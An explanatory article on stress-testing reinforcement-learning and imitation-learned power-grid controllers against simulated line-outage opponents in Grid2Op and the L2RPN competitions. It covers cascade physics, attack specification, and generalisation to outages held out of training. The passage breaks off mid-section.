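# Testing and hardening reinforcement-learning controllers against power-line attacks

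## Power lines, overloads and learned controllers

A transmission grid carries high-voltage electricity from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the substations where local distribution begins. Control-room engineers watch it around the clock and step in when a line is overloaded. Since 2019, researchers have trained computer programs to do part of this work on simulated grids, mostly with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually improves its rule for choosing them. This rule is the policy, also called the controller or the agent.

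A policy learns from the situations it encounters in training, and in ordinary operating data little goes wrong on the grid. If a line is lost, the policy may face power flows it has never encountered. In a line attack, a simulated opponent deliberately forces a line out of service, and the controller cannot reconnect it for a set time. Researchers use these attacks on public test grids to find where a controller fails, and then train or equip it to fail less often.

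### How one lost line overloads the next

Current spreads over every path between a generator and a customer, and paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current) carry more of it. Nobody can therefore send power from a particular generator to a particular customer. When a line drops out, its power moves to the remaining paths. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in their survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this can overload lines that were well within their limits a moment earlier.

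A power line has a thermal limit on its current because current heats the conductor, making it lengthen and sag towards the ground. Line loading, written ρ (rho), is the current on a line divided by this limit, so a line with ρ above 1 is overloaded. Protection equipment then disconnects the line, because an outage is usually better than permanent damage.

Simulators copy this protection in simplified form. Most of the tests run on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. According to its settings page, *Parameters*, a line may stay above its limit for a fixed number of consecutive steps (two by default) before it trips, while a line above a second, higher threshold trips immediately. In this year's competition, the allowance is three five-minute steps and the immediate trip occurs above twice the limit, according to *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha,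 van der Burg and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose three identical lines connect a group of power stations to a city and together carry 270 MW. Each has a limit of 120 MW. (Megawatts can stand in for current as long as the voltage stays steady.) Each line carries 90 MW, a loading of 0.75. If one line fails, the other two carry 135 MW each, a loading of 1.125, and under the 2026 settings a controller has about 15 minutes to act. If it does nothing and a second line trips, the last line has to carry all 270 MW. Its loading is then 2.25, which is above the threshold for immediate disconnection, so it trips too and the city loses power. Two identical lines would actually use up their allowed overload time on the same step and trip together, which would also cut off the city.

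In a cascade, overloaded lines disconnect automatically, one after another, until customers lose supply. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes real blackouts this way.

Engineers have a number for how much of a lost line's power ends up on another line, the line-outage distribution factor. In the example each surviving line picks up 45 of the 90 MW, so the factor is 0.5. In general, if line $e$ carried $f_e$ before it failed, the new flow on line $\ell$ is

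$$f_\ell^{(e)} = f_\ell + L_{\ell,e}\, f_e .$$

The factor $L_{\ell,e}$ follows from a simpler quantity, $\Phi_{\ell,i}$, which is the change in flow on line $\ell$ when one unit of power enters the grid at point $i$ and leaves at a fixed reference point. For a line $e$ that runs from $i$ to $j$,

$$L_{\ell,e} = \frac{\Phi_{\ell,i}-\Phi_{\ell,j}}{1-(\Phi_{e,i}-\Phi_{e,j})} .$$

One unit sent from the power stations to the city puts a third of a unit on each of the three lines, so $L = \tfrac{1}{3}/(1-\tfrac{1}{3}) = 0.5$, as before. With two lines left, each carries half of the unit and the factor becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}/(1-\tfrac{1}{2}) = 1$, so if a second line fails, all of its power moves to the third. With one line left, the denominator is zero because that line is a bridge, and losing it splits the network and leaves no other path for its power.

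Because the factor doubled after the first outage, a table of factors computed for the intact grid understates the effect of the second. The formula also uses the DC approximation, which ignores losses, voltage variation and reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing work). NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 benchmarking report by Britain's system operator, puts the difference from a full alternating-current calculation at usually about 1 to 2% and at worst about 25%, with systematic errors when the network is under stress. An attack puts the network under stress, so a quick estimate is least reliable when a controller most needs it.

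Operators try to run the grid so that the first loss never starts a cascade. A grid is N-1 secure if it survives the loss of any one line, transformer or generator, and N-k secure if it survives the loss of any k of them. The three-line corridor is not N-1 secure at 270 MW, but it would be at 240 MW, because any two of its lines can carry that much together. A cautious operator would therefore use only 240 MW of the corridor's 360 MW nominal capacity. Even at 240 MW, a second outage would put the last line at twice its limit.

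TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, runs such checks for each hour of the following day. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) defines the operator's main security measure as the highest loading on any monitored branch after any single outage in the contingency set. It explains that a value below 100% means only that the DC calculation shows no thermal overload. Voltage problems or instability could still occur.

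### Moving generation or moving connections

With one line gone, the two remaining lines in the corridor carry 30 MW more than they should. The most direct remedy is redispatch, which changes the output of generators. The operator cuts generation by 30 MW at the sending end and raises it by 30 MW on the city's side. This works, but it costs money because someone has to pay the generators' owners for departing from their schedules.

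A topology action instead changes the network, by opening or closing a line or by moving connections inside a substation. Lines, generators and customers in a substation connect to conductors called busbars, and splitting them between two separate busbars turns one node of the network into two. Power then has to take different routes. No such action would help if the corridor were the only way into the city, but if there were another route, the right split might shift the surplus 30 MW onto it at almost no cost. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, note that the circuit breakers are already installed and often withstand tens of thousands of operations, and that a change in topology can shift flows across the whole network, whereas a change in generation has a more local effect.

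Choosing a topology action is hard because there are so many. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55, according to *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built with several grid operators. The number roughly doubles with each further element, and on the larger test grids a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations. Nobody can run a full power-flow calculation for all of them in five minutes, which is the main reason researchers turned to learned policies. The slow computation happens during training, so the policy can choose an action quickly when an overload occurs.

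### Grid control as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs the task in a standard form, the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the grid is in a state $s_t$, the policy picks an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and the grid moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and returns a reward $r_t$. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected sum

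$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Each step on a simulated grid represents five minutes, and an episode lasts a week (2,016 steps) or a month. The policy observes the flow on each line, production and consumption at each node, how the elements are connected, and how long each disconnected line must stay out. It can then switch equipment, redispatch generators or do nothing. By default, Grid2Op allows one substation change and one line switch per step, and the policy may have to wait before changing the same equipment again. The policy can also simulate a proposed action before taking it, much as a human operator would run a study. The episode ends early if there is a blackout, which in most versions means that a customer or generator has lost its connection to the grid.

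Researchers choose the reward that a policy is trained to maximise. In RL2Grid, it is a weighted sum of a small bonus for every step survived, a term that rises with the spare capacity on the lines and turns negative when they overload, and a penalty for energy losses and redispatch costs. The weights therefore affect what the policy learns to do.

The opponent's choices are part of $p$, the rule by which one state leads to the next, so the notation has no separate symbol for the opponent. Marot and colleagues describe the grid as fully observable, but the policy's observations do not include when the next attack is due. Two opponents can therefore produce identical observations and still lead to quite different later states.

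### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

RTE, the French transmission operator, started the competition series Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) in 2019, on a toy grid of 14 substations. RTE's simulator Grid2Op replaced an earlier one in 2020 and is now one of the Linux Foundation's energy projects. It sets up the scenarios, enforces the rules and passes the electrical calculation to a separate power-flow program, so researchers can plug in an industrial one.

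The competitions grew harder over time. The spring 2020 competition used a 36-substation grid. Later that year, one track added an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines, and another used a 118-substation grid to test energy mixes the entrants had not seen. More than 300 people took part across the two tracks. The 2021 edition had the controller raise an alarm when it needed human help. The 2022 and 2023 editions used a power system with very little fossil generation, and the 2026 edition combines line attacks, batteries and renewables on a 118-bus grid with 186 lines. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a version in which several agents share control of one grid.

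By default, the competition rules describe what van der Sar and colleagues call an N-0 setting, in which the controller must keep the grid running as it stands but does not have to keep it ready for the next failure. Real operators work to N-1, which does require that readiness. An opponent narrows the gap indirectly, because a controller that leaves no margin will eventually lose a line it needs.

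Some successful controllers also do without learning. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the second- and third-placed entries in 2022 used no learned policy. The 2026 controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues, which ranked among the top five, relies on optimisation and short simulations. The team tried adding learned parts at three points and found no measurable benefit, though they limit this conclusion to the models and features they tested.

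### The distance to a real control room

Software that proposes topology changes is already in use. NESO found such tools at least partly operational at 13 transmission operators, with recorded savings of up to $100 million. But it found that they run in test environments or give the control room limited support, and that only a handful of operators had begun to add machine learning.

TenneT's GridOptions is the best documented of these tools. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that recommends topology changes to operators for the same day or the next. Koster's 2025 thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, draws on observation in TenneT's control room. It counts GridOptions among the first AI-based aids in such a room and notes that advice flows only from the tool to the person. According to Groeneveld and colleagues, GridOptions combines dynamic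 programming (which solves a long problem by solving its shorter parts) with rules of thumb from grid engineers. It contains no policy trained by reinforcement learning, though the label "AI" might suggest one.

Those trained policies are still in research projects. The largest in Europe is AI4REALNET, which has RTE and TenneT among its partners and runs until March 2027. In *AINETUS*, a February presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa (2026) lists reinforcement-learning assistants built on Grid2Op that the partners were still testing, and insists that humans remain accountable for decisions. The tests take place in simulation. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Union's public summary of the project up to September 2025, mentions 12 evaluation scenarios and programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures.

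Practice in the United States is similar. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as decision support in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). In California, AI agents now review more than 500 outage requests a night, according to the vendor's account in Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, but human reviewers make the final decisions and the agents do not switch lines. None of these accounts describes a learned policy that operates a transmission grid without a person approving its actions.

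NESO lists drawbacks of learned methods that help to explain the caution, including fragility when the network changes and less reliable accuracy on unseen data.

### Four ways for conditions to be unfamiliar

Conditions are out-of-distribution (OOD) for a policy if its training data did not contain them or contained them very rarely. A neural network returns an action for any input of the right shape, so in an OOD state it returns an action of unknown quality without an error message. On a power grid, at least four things can be new, and a policy that copes with one may fail on another.

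A controller can face unfamiliar demand and generation even when every line is in place, for example during a cold spell or in a year when wind power doubles. The 2020 track on energy mixes tested a mild form of this. Entrants trained controllers on five mixes with between 10% and 30% renewables, then faced other mixes within that range. Success there shows that a policy can interpolate, but it is little evidence of how the policy would perform on a grid with 50% renewables.

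Losing a line can put the policy in an unfamiliar situation even when demand looks normal. The outage changes the distribution factors, which changes the effect of every action the policy has learned. A busbar split that relieved an overload on the intact grid may now make it worse.

An unfamiliar attacker may cause outages that the policy has encountered individually before, but differ from earlier opponents in which lines it prefers to attack, how long it waits, and whether it attacks again before the grid has recovered. In the notation above, $p$ has changed, although the individual states may look the same. A policy trained against one opponent can learn to depend on that opponent's attack patterns.

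An unfamiliar grid is the most drastic case, because the lists of observations and actions change as well. A standard neural network with a fixed number of inputs cannot run on a grid of a different size. Graph neural networks can run on one because they apply the same computation to every node and its neighbours, but they may not control it well.

Real disturbances can combine these changes, as when a storm raises wind output and takes down a line in the same hour. In a test, it is better to make one change at a time, because otherwise it is impossible to tell which change caused a failure.

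### Why ordinary training data is not enough

Most steps in an ordinary scenario are calm, and nearly all L2RPN entries since 2019 use the learned policy only when the loading on at least one line reaches a chosen activation threshold. Below that threshold, the controller does nothing or follows a simple rule. This concentrates learning on the stressed steps but cannot create more of them. In ordinary data, stressed steps come from demand peaks and planned maintenance, which repeatedly stress the same weak parts of the grid.

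The space of possible line outages is far larger. A grid with 186 lines has 186 single outages, 17,205 pairs and more than a million triples, and the effects of each depend on the level of demand. As a policy learns from its own experience, it also gets better at avoiding trouble, so it collects less and less data on how to handle it.

Some benchmarks add random line failures to the training data. The opponent in RL2Grid, for example, disconnects a line at random to represent events such as bad weather. This is useful, but random sampling can miss the worst-case outages that an attacker would look for. Suppose a policy handles 183 of the 186 single-line outages well and fails on the other three. A random failure hits one of those three about once in 62 draws, so a short test may well miss them, but an attacker who knows about them needs only one attempt.

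Timing matters in the same way. If the three-line corridor carries 230 MW, losing a line leaves the other two at 115 MW each, a loading of 0.96, and nothing further happens. At 270 MW, the same outage starts a cascade. A random fault is equally likely at either time, but an attacker can wait until the corridor carries 270 MW.

Under the outage formula, losing line $e$ shifts $L_{\ell,e} f_e$ of power onto line $\ell$. The damage therefore depends on how much power the lost line carried, where that power goes, and how little spare capacity is left there. The 2020 opponent used the first factor and chose among the most loaded lines. This is a reasonable proxy but sometimes a poor one. Losing a heavily loaded line does little damage if its power spreads thinly over a dozen half-empty neighbours, and losing a moderately loaded line can do a lot if a neighbouring line is nearly full.

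## Specifying the attack

The opponents in the 2020 and 2026 L2RPN competitions both use line loading to choose which lines to attack, although loading is an imperfect guide to the damage an outage will do. They use loading in different ways, and they also differ in how often they attack and how many lines they can disconnect at once. A claim that a controller survives line attacks therefore means little unless the tester specifies which lines the opponent can attack, how many it can attack at once, how often, for how long, its attack budget, what information it receives, and whether it reacts to the controller.

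### One attack a day: the 2020 opponent

The organisers of the 2020 robustness track told entrants to expect an opponent to attack every day at varying times, and suggested they think of this as a cyberattack. They disclosed this on the official competition page, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), but kept the test scenarios hidden.

In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020), the opponent can attack ten of the grid's 59 lines. Once in each 24-hour period, at a random time, it disconnects one of the ten, and the controller cannot reconnect that line for four hours (48 steps). The outage lasts longer if the controller does not reconnect the line as soon as it can.

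Marot and colleagues summarise the choice of target as "one of the most loaded lines", but the actual rule is different. If line $i$ has loading $\rho_i$ at the moment of the attack, and its average loading over time is $\alpha_i$, the opponent picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\rho_i/\alpha_i}{\sum_j \rho_j/\alpha_j},$$

where the sum runs over the attackable lines still in service. What counts is how busy a line is by its own standards. Suppose line A has a loading of 0.5 and an average of 0.25, while line B has a loading of 0.9 and an average of 0.6. Their weights are 2 and 1.5. If these are the only two targets, the opponent attacks A 57% of the time, although B is much closer to its limit.

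The competition's settings allow a stronger version of this. Grid2Op's documentation page *Opponent Modeling* lists the averages for the ten lines, which run from 0.2 to 0.6. The line with the lowest average has a weight of 2 at 40% of its limit, while the line with the highest average has a weight of only 1.67 at 100%.

Omnes and colleagues divided by the average because they wanted two things from the opponent. Its attacks should be dangerous, and they should also fall fairly evenly across the lines, both for realism and to keep entrants from predicting them. As an objective for the opponent, this is

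$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t + \mu \max_{i,j} |n_i - n_j|\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the controller's reward, $n_i$ is the number of attacks on line $i$ during the scenario, and $\mu$ sets the importance of an even spread. They did not solve this problem. Their weighting rule is a hand-made compromise, in which the current loading stands for danger and the division by the average evens out the attacks.

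The timing rule sets one attack per 24-hour period, but the time between attacks varies. An attack late in one period and another early in the next can start just four hours apart, so the second line may go out as soon as the first becomes available again. At the other extreme, almost 48 hours can pass between attacks. The rule also makes attacks partly predictable. Once a period's attack is over, the controller will not be attacked again until the next period, and if the first 18 hours pass without an attack, one will come within the next six. A policy that observes the time could learn to use this pattern, which would not help it against real faults.

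### Three regional opponents: AI4RealNet 2026

The 2026 competition, the AI4RealNet challenge, removes that regularity. Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe three separate opponents, each assigned its own region of the 118-bus grid. The three can attack 6, 10 and 6 lines respectively. Each opponent draws a hidden attack schedule at the start of an episode. The idle time before an attack follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 30 hours, and an attack lasts two hours on average.

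Under a geometric distribution, the chance that an idle region's next attack falls due is the same at every step, however long ago the last one was. With five-minute steps, that chance is 1 in 360 per step, or about 55% over 24 hours. In Grid2Op's code for this type of opponent, an attack's duration is also partly random, combining a fixed time for safety procedures with a random time for investigation and repair.

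The target depends on rank. The opponent sorts the region's $n$ attackable lines from least to most loaded, numbers them $k = 0, 1, \dots, n-1$, and gives each the weight

$$w_k = 4^{\,k/(n-1)} .$$

The most loaded line is therefore always four times as likely to be attacked as the least loaded one. For a region with four lines, the weights add up to 9.11 and the probabilities are as follows.

| Line | $k$ | Weight | Probability |
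|---|---|---|---|
| Least loaded | 0 | 1.00 | 11% |
| Second | 1 | 1.59 | 17% |
| Third | 2 | 2.52 | 28% |
| Most loaded | 3 | 4.00 | 44% |

In the challenge's own regions, the most loaded line receives 30% of the attacks if the region has six lines and 18% if it has ten. This preference is mild, and it ignores the size of the differences in loading, so a line at 0.95 has the same advantage over the next line in the ranking whether that line is at 0.94 or 0.30.

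In the earlier example, the 2020 rule attacks line B, the one at 0.9, 43% of the time, so it favors line A. The 2026 rule favors B, attacking it 80% of the time. The 2026 rule doesn't correct for a line's usual loading, so a line that is always busy will receive more than its share of attacks.

The 2020 and 2026 opponents cause similar total outage time. The 2020 opponent makes seven attacks a week, totalling 28 hours. In 2026, each region has an attack about every 32 hours, so the whole grid has nearly 16 a week, totalling about 31 hours. The 2026 attacks are shorter and can overlap. If the three schedules are independent and every attack goes ahead, attacks keep at least one line out about 18% of the time and two or more out about 1% of the time, which is less than two hours a week.

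The challenge cancels a scheduled attack if one of the region's attackable lines is already out. Over the same 764 runs, Krame Kadurha and colleagues counted between 62 and 3,513 actual attacks, depending on the controller. A tester should log the attacks that occur as well as those scheduled.

### Budgets and cooldowns

Grid2Op also applies its own rules to every opponent. According to its source code, a separate module checks each proposed attack before it takes effect. The module rejects an attack if it is longer than a set maximum, or if its duration multiplied by the cost per step exceeds the opponent's current budget. It does not shorten attacks that are too long, so when durations are random, a low maximum silently removes the longest outages from the test.

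In the Grid2Op budget code, an attack's cost per step is the number of lines and substations it affects. A four-hour attack costs 48 units on one line and 96 on two. The 2020 settings add 0.16667 units to the budget per step, or 48 a day, which is exactly enough for one single-line attack. A two-line attack would need two days' budget. Omnes and colleagues instead mention a fixed cost of 1 for each attack.

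The opponent starts with a budget of 144 units. A comment beside this number in the documentation gives midday on the first day as the earliest time for an attack. Under the current code, however, 144 units are enough for three attacks from the start, so the first can come in the first hour. A starting budget of 24 would make midday the earliest time. Grid2Op's example for the 14-substation grid starts the budget at zero and adds 0.5 units per step, which prevents attacks for the first eight hours. After that, only the cooldown limits them.

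The name "cooldown" is also misleading. The documentation defines it as the minimum time between two attacks, but the code adds each new cooldown to whatever remains of the old one. The next attack can come as soon as the current period ends, which may be much sooner than one full cooldown after the last attack. Testers who need a guaranteed recovery time have to program it separately.

### What the opponent knows and whether it reacts

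Omnes and colleagues give the opponent the same observation as the controller. Grid2Op can also supply the action the controller has just chosen, the changes about to happen on the grid, the remaining budget and whether the last attack failed. According to the documentation, an opponent can also look one step further ahead than the controller. The 2020 and 2026 opponents use almost none of this. Their code reads the loading of the attackable lines and whether those lines are in service.

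The controller influences the attacks because its actions change the line loadings, which affect the odds of each line being attacked. Two controllers tested with the same random seeds can therefore lose different lines. Grid2Op has an opponent that replays the attacks from a stored run, so every controller faces the same outages. The documentation recommends recording the attacks with a do-nothing agent, or at least one that leaves generation and storage alone. Replaying attacks makes the comparison cleaner, but the attacks no longer depend on the loadings that each controller creates.

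A truly reactive attacker would choose the outage that most hurts the controller it faces. Grid2Op's documentation describes a hypothetical "oracle" that simulates every outage on the list against the controller and then carries out the worst. A controller that survived that attack would survive any other single attack on the list in that episode. The oracle is very hard to build, and the documentation presents the existing rules as rough substitutes for it. Omnes and colleagues did not train an attacker because they would have needed reliable and diverse controllers to train it against. Krame Kadurha and colleagues call for attackers with explicit goals, information and resources, which could adapt their timing and targets. All of these attackers target the grid itself, and falsifying the controller's measurements is a separate kind of attack.

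### Planned, random and simultaneous outages

A planned outage affects power flows in the same way as an attack on the same line, and the controller cannot end either one early. But in RL2Grid, as Marchesini and colleagues explain, the state includes the maintenance schedule, while the opponent disconnects lines without warning. The 2026 controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues looks an hour ahead for announced outages and prepares the grid if necessary. This function helped it complete 706 of 764 runs, compared with 689 without it. A test with planned outages therefore measures how well the controller prepares for a known event, while an unannounced attack tests the margin it keeps at all times and how it responds afterwards.

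Benchmarks with similar names can differ on whether they include maintenance. RL2Grid lists it as a feature of its 14-bus grid, while *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes a 14-bus environment without it. A tester should record whether maintenance is on, especially because an attack during planned work on another line leaves the grid in an N-2 state, with two lines out, even though the rules allow only one attack at a time.

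Uniformly random outages give every line on the list the same chance of attack, regardless of loading, so A and B would each receive half of the attacks. This suits a tester who wants to know how a controller copes with an average fault, and the results are easy to interpret, but it is a weak way to find rare failures. Grid2Op's documentation warns that its random-line opponent is "not uniform", so anyone who needs equal probabilities should count the attacks on each line.

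Simultaneous attacks are the hardest to specify because the number of combinations grows quickly. The 22 attackable lines in the 2026 challenge form 231 pairs. Each regional opponent keeps only one line disconnected at a time, so attacks can produce only 156 of these pairs, along with 360 triples. The Grid2Op code for regional opponents merges attacks that happen to coincide, without selecting pairs for their joint effect as a coordinated attacker would. A tester concerned about coordination should choose pairs directly and state the delay between the two outages, because even ten minutes gives the controller two chances to act.

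### Realism, severity and solvability

An attack that no controller can survive is easy to design. Grid2Op's documentation gives the example of an opponent that disconnects every line to one customer. The episode ends at once, so the result can't be used to judge the controller. Omnes and colleagues restricted their opponent because, they argue, letting it disconnect a line at every step would make the problem unrealistic and probably impossible to solve.

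They also limited the attack to lines that undergo maintenance, to keep the difficulty down. Controllers had already trained on outages of these lines, but with advance notice, so the 2020 test made the timing unfamiliar more than the outage itself. The restriction is reasonable for a competition, but the results provide little evidence of how controllers would handle attacks on the other 49 lines.

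The opponent still made the task much harder. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the robustness track used the same grid as the spring competition, which had no opponent. Omnes and colleagues tested a simple rule, which only reconnects lines, on both. It scored 25.75 without the opponent and 10.76 with it, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing a scenario scores 80.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues provide a lower and an upper reference for the 2026 challenge. Doing nothing completed 152 of their 764 runs, while a version of their controller that faced 2,378 attacks completed 679. The test therefore defeats a passive controller most of the time, but most runs can be completed. Testers should check for a similar gap before comparing policies, because they cannot rank policies with a test that all of them pass or all of them fail.

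Under the 2020 rules on CodaLab, an episode ends if the grid blacks out or splits in two, so any line whose loss directly causes either has to come off the list. So does any outage that pushes another line above twice its limit and starts a cascade within the same step, before the controller can act. Whether an outage does this depends on demand. In the three-line corridor from the previous section, losing two lines at 270 MW trips the third immediately. At 230 MW, the third line carries 1.92 times its limit, and the controller has a few steps to find a remedy. The tester should therefore check each outage at several levels of demand, and check pairs separately, since two lines that are harmless to lose alone may together be a customer's only supply.

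The attack list should include only outages after which at least one quick action can bring the grid back within its limits. Grid2Op's documentation calls this criterion N-1 security with corrective actions. It is better than excluding every outage that a do-nothing controller fails to survive, because those are the cases in which a good controller can do better than doing nothing. The corrective action must also keep working until the attack ends. For example, if the corridor needs 30 MW of relief, a 60 MWh battery on the city's side can cover a two-hour attack but runs out halfway through a four-hour one.

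A search that finds no such action does not prove that none exists, particularly when there are tens of thousands of substation configurations. Doubtful outages are best kept in a separate group with their own score. The results should also name the excluded outages, because they are real weaknesses of the grid even if no controller could have countered them.

The protection settings affect solvability as much as the opponent does. CodaLab's page gives the overload allowance as two steps in its rules but three in its list of parameters. The one-step difference is five minutes, which is a long time in a cascade, so it is safer to copy the values from the running simulator than from a description.

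### A specification to fill in

A tester can replace the right-hand column below, which contains the 2020 opponent as an example.

| Item | What to state | Example: L2RPN 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Size, version, controls available | 36 substations, 59 lines; topology and redispatch |
| Protection | Overload allowance, immediate trip, end of episode | 3 steps in the parameter list; above 200%; lost customer, too many lost plants or split grid |
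| Attackable lines | Names and reason for choice | Ten named lines, all subject to maintenance |
| Excluded outages | Names, demand levels and reason | The other 49 lines, to limit difficulty |
| Lines at once | Number, and delay between outages | One |
| Timing | Distribution, earliest attack, shortest gap | Random time in each 24-hour period; starts at least 4 hours apart |
| Duration | Fixed or random, with maximum | 48 steps (4 hours) |
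| Budget | Start, refill and cost | 144 units; 0.16667 per step; 1 per line per step |
| Choice of target | Exact formula | Loading divided by the line's average loading |
| Opponent's information | Every input it uses | Loading and status of the ten lines |
| Reaction to the controller | None, through loadings, or deliberate | Through loadings only |
| Controller's information | Attack rule, times, maintenance schedule | Rule disclosed; attack times hidden; maintenance announced |
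| Other outages | Planned work, random faults | Planned maintenance |
| Records | Seeds, and each attempted and actual attack | Line, start step and duration for every attack |

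## Testing on outages left out of training

An attack specification defines which lines an opponent can disconnect, and the tester decides which of those outages the controller trains on. If it trains on all of them, a high score may only mean that it has memorised what worked. Holding some outages back tests generalisation better, but what the score shows depends on which ones the tester held back.

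### What to hold back

Evaluations usually hold back scenarios, which are time series of demand and generation. Testing on new scenarios measures whether a controller can handle another week of weather and demand on a familiar grid. It does not measure how the controller handles the loss of a line that was in service throughout training. Each scenario should be used only for training or only for testing. Steps five minutes apart are almost identical and consecutive days are often similar, so splitting by step or by day would put near-copies of the test data into the training set.

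To hold back an outage, the tester has to make sure the controller never trains with that line out of service. Removing the line from the opponent's list is not enough, because the line can also go out for maintenance or trip on an overload, and the controller can disconnect it if its actions include line switching. A tester who can't block all of these should at least log them.

Lines that do the same job have to be left out of training together. In the three-line corridor from the earlier example, all three lines are identical, so training with the first one out exposes a controller to the same flows as losing the second. The controller would then pass a test on the second line without generalising at all. Results for single outages also don't apply to pairs of outages.

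Splitting the training and test data by energy mix leaves the power network unchanged. This split tests interpolation if the test mixes lie within the training range, and extrapolation if they lie outside it.

Leaving a whole grid out of training requires a controller that can run on grids of different sizes. Good performance on the new grid would be good evidence that the controller had learned something general about power flows, but poor performance would be hard to interpret because so much changes at once. If the transferred policy runs with a runtime check, the score measures the two together. Performance against attackers not seen in training has to be tested separately.

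Whatever the split, the tester also needs a reference controller of the same type, trained on the held-back conditions. Without it, a low score could mean only that those conditions are harder for any controller.

### Six outages for training, two for the test

In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) split data from the 14-substation grid by both scenario and missing line, and trained a reference model. They describe their study as the first to investigate whether graph neural networks can generalise topology control to unfamiliar network configurations.

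Their policies are neural networks trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The expert they imitate is a program that finds actions by simulating every candidate. Action accuracy is the share of situations in which the network picks the same action as the expert.

The experts come from the team's earlier study. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, built two of them, and both do nothing while every line is below 97% of its limit. Above that threshold, the greedy expert picks the substation change that gives the lowest maximum loading, $\rho^{\max}(a)$. The N-1 expert also prepares for the next failure. It keeps only the actions that leave no line overloaded, simulates the loss of each line $e$ in a list $D$ after each of these actions, and picks

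$$a^* = \arg\min_{a:\,\rho^{\max}(a)<1}\; \max_{e \in D}\; \rho^{\max}(a, e).$$

If no action qualifies, it falls back on the greedy rule.

The data cover 997 of 1,000 scenarios, each 28 days long. The power-flow solver failed in the other three. The team split the scenarios into single days, each starting with everything at a substation connected to one busbar. For training, the N-1 expert ran the intact grid, and the greedy expert ran the grid with line 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 12 out all day. The held-out data come from the greedy expert with line 1 or 3 out. Both sets use 70% of the scenarios for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. This gives about 196,000 training decisions and 12,724 test decisions on the held-out outages.

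De Jong and colleagues trained a plain network, which reads the grid as one long list of numbers, and two graph networks, with five copies of each. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. "Trained" conditions are the intact grid and the six training outages.

| Line conditions | Scenarios | Plain network | Homogeneous graph | Heterogeneous graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Training | 79.2 | 75.2 | 83.2 |
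| Trained | New | 76.6 | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Held out | Training | 35.0 | 63.4 | 67.9 |
| Held out | New | 34.7 | 61.1 | 65.1 |

New scenarios lowered the plain network's score by less than three points, while new outages lowered it by more than 40, even with demand from the training scenarios. When all the test scenarios were new, the plain network scored 76.6% on outages seen in training and 34.7% on new ones, compared with 78.5% and 65.1% for the heterogeneous graph network. A heterogeneous network trained on the held-out outages reached 80.7% on them, so these decisions are about as easy to learn as the others. The graph structure therefore removes much of the loss, but the network still scores almost 16 points lower than one trained on those outages.

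Splitting the data by scenario alone would have ranked the plain network above the homogeneous graph network, but the homogeneous network is 26 points ahead on the outages left out of training.

Some of the plain network's fall may come from the change of expert. The training data mix two experts, while the held-out data come only from the greedy one. A network trained on the mix has to detect that a line is missing in order to switch to copying the greedy expert.

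The choice of lines also limits the result. In the 2024 study, the greedy expert completed 99.7% of days with line 2 out and 94.8% with line 6 out, but failed almost every day when most of the lines on the low-voltage side were out. The team chose training outages that the expert handled well, and a test of imitation needs usable expert decisions for the held-out outages too. The test therefore can't cover the outages that defeat the expert, which are the ones an attacker would want. With only two held-out lines, it is also unclear how much the result depends on the choice of lines.

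### Two ways to draw the grid as a graph

All three types of network produce one number for each generator, customer load and line end, 56 in total on this grid. A number above 0.5 marks that object for a move to the other busbar of its substation. The combined moves may not form a permitted action, so a final step replaces them with the nearest permitted action.

In the plain network, each position in the input list has its own weights. When a line is out, its measurements are set to zero and its busbar entry to −1. Lines 1 and 3 were always in service in the training data, so the weights for their entries were never trained on those values. What the network learned from the zeros of line 0 doesn't transfer to line 1, because the two lines use different weights. This probably explains the collapse, though the experiment doesn't separate this cause from others.

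A graph neural network starts with a short list of numbers describing each object, then repeatedly updates each list using the lists of the object's neighbours. It applies the same weights to every object, so what it learns about one missing line can apply wherever a line is missing.

The two graph networks differ in which objects count as neighbours. In the homogeneous graph, an object's neighbours are the others on its busbar and, for a line end, the other end of the line. The network gives all of them the same weights. Suppose a substation has a customer on one busbar and two lines on the other. Whether to move the customer to the other busbar depends on how heavily loaded those lines are, but the graph doesn't link the customer to them. Their data can reach the customer only through the rest of the grid, if at all, and the network can't distinguish them from objects at another substation.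 De Jong and colleagues call this problem busbar information asymmetry.

Their heterogeneous graph adds the missing links and gives each kind of link its own weights. If $\mathbf{h}_{u,k}$ is the list for object $u$ after $k$ rounds, the update is

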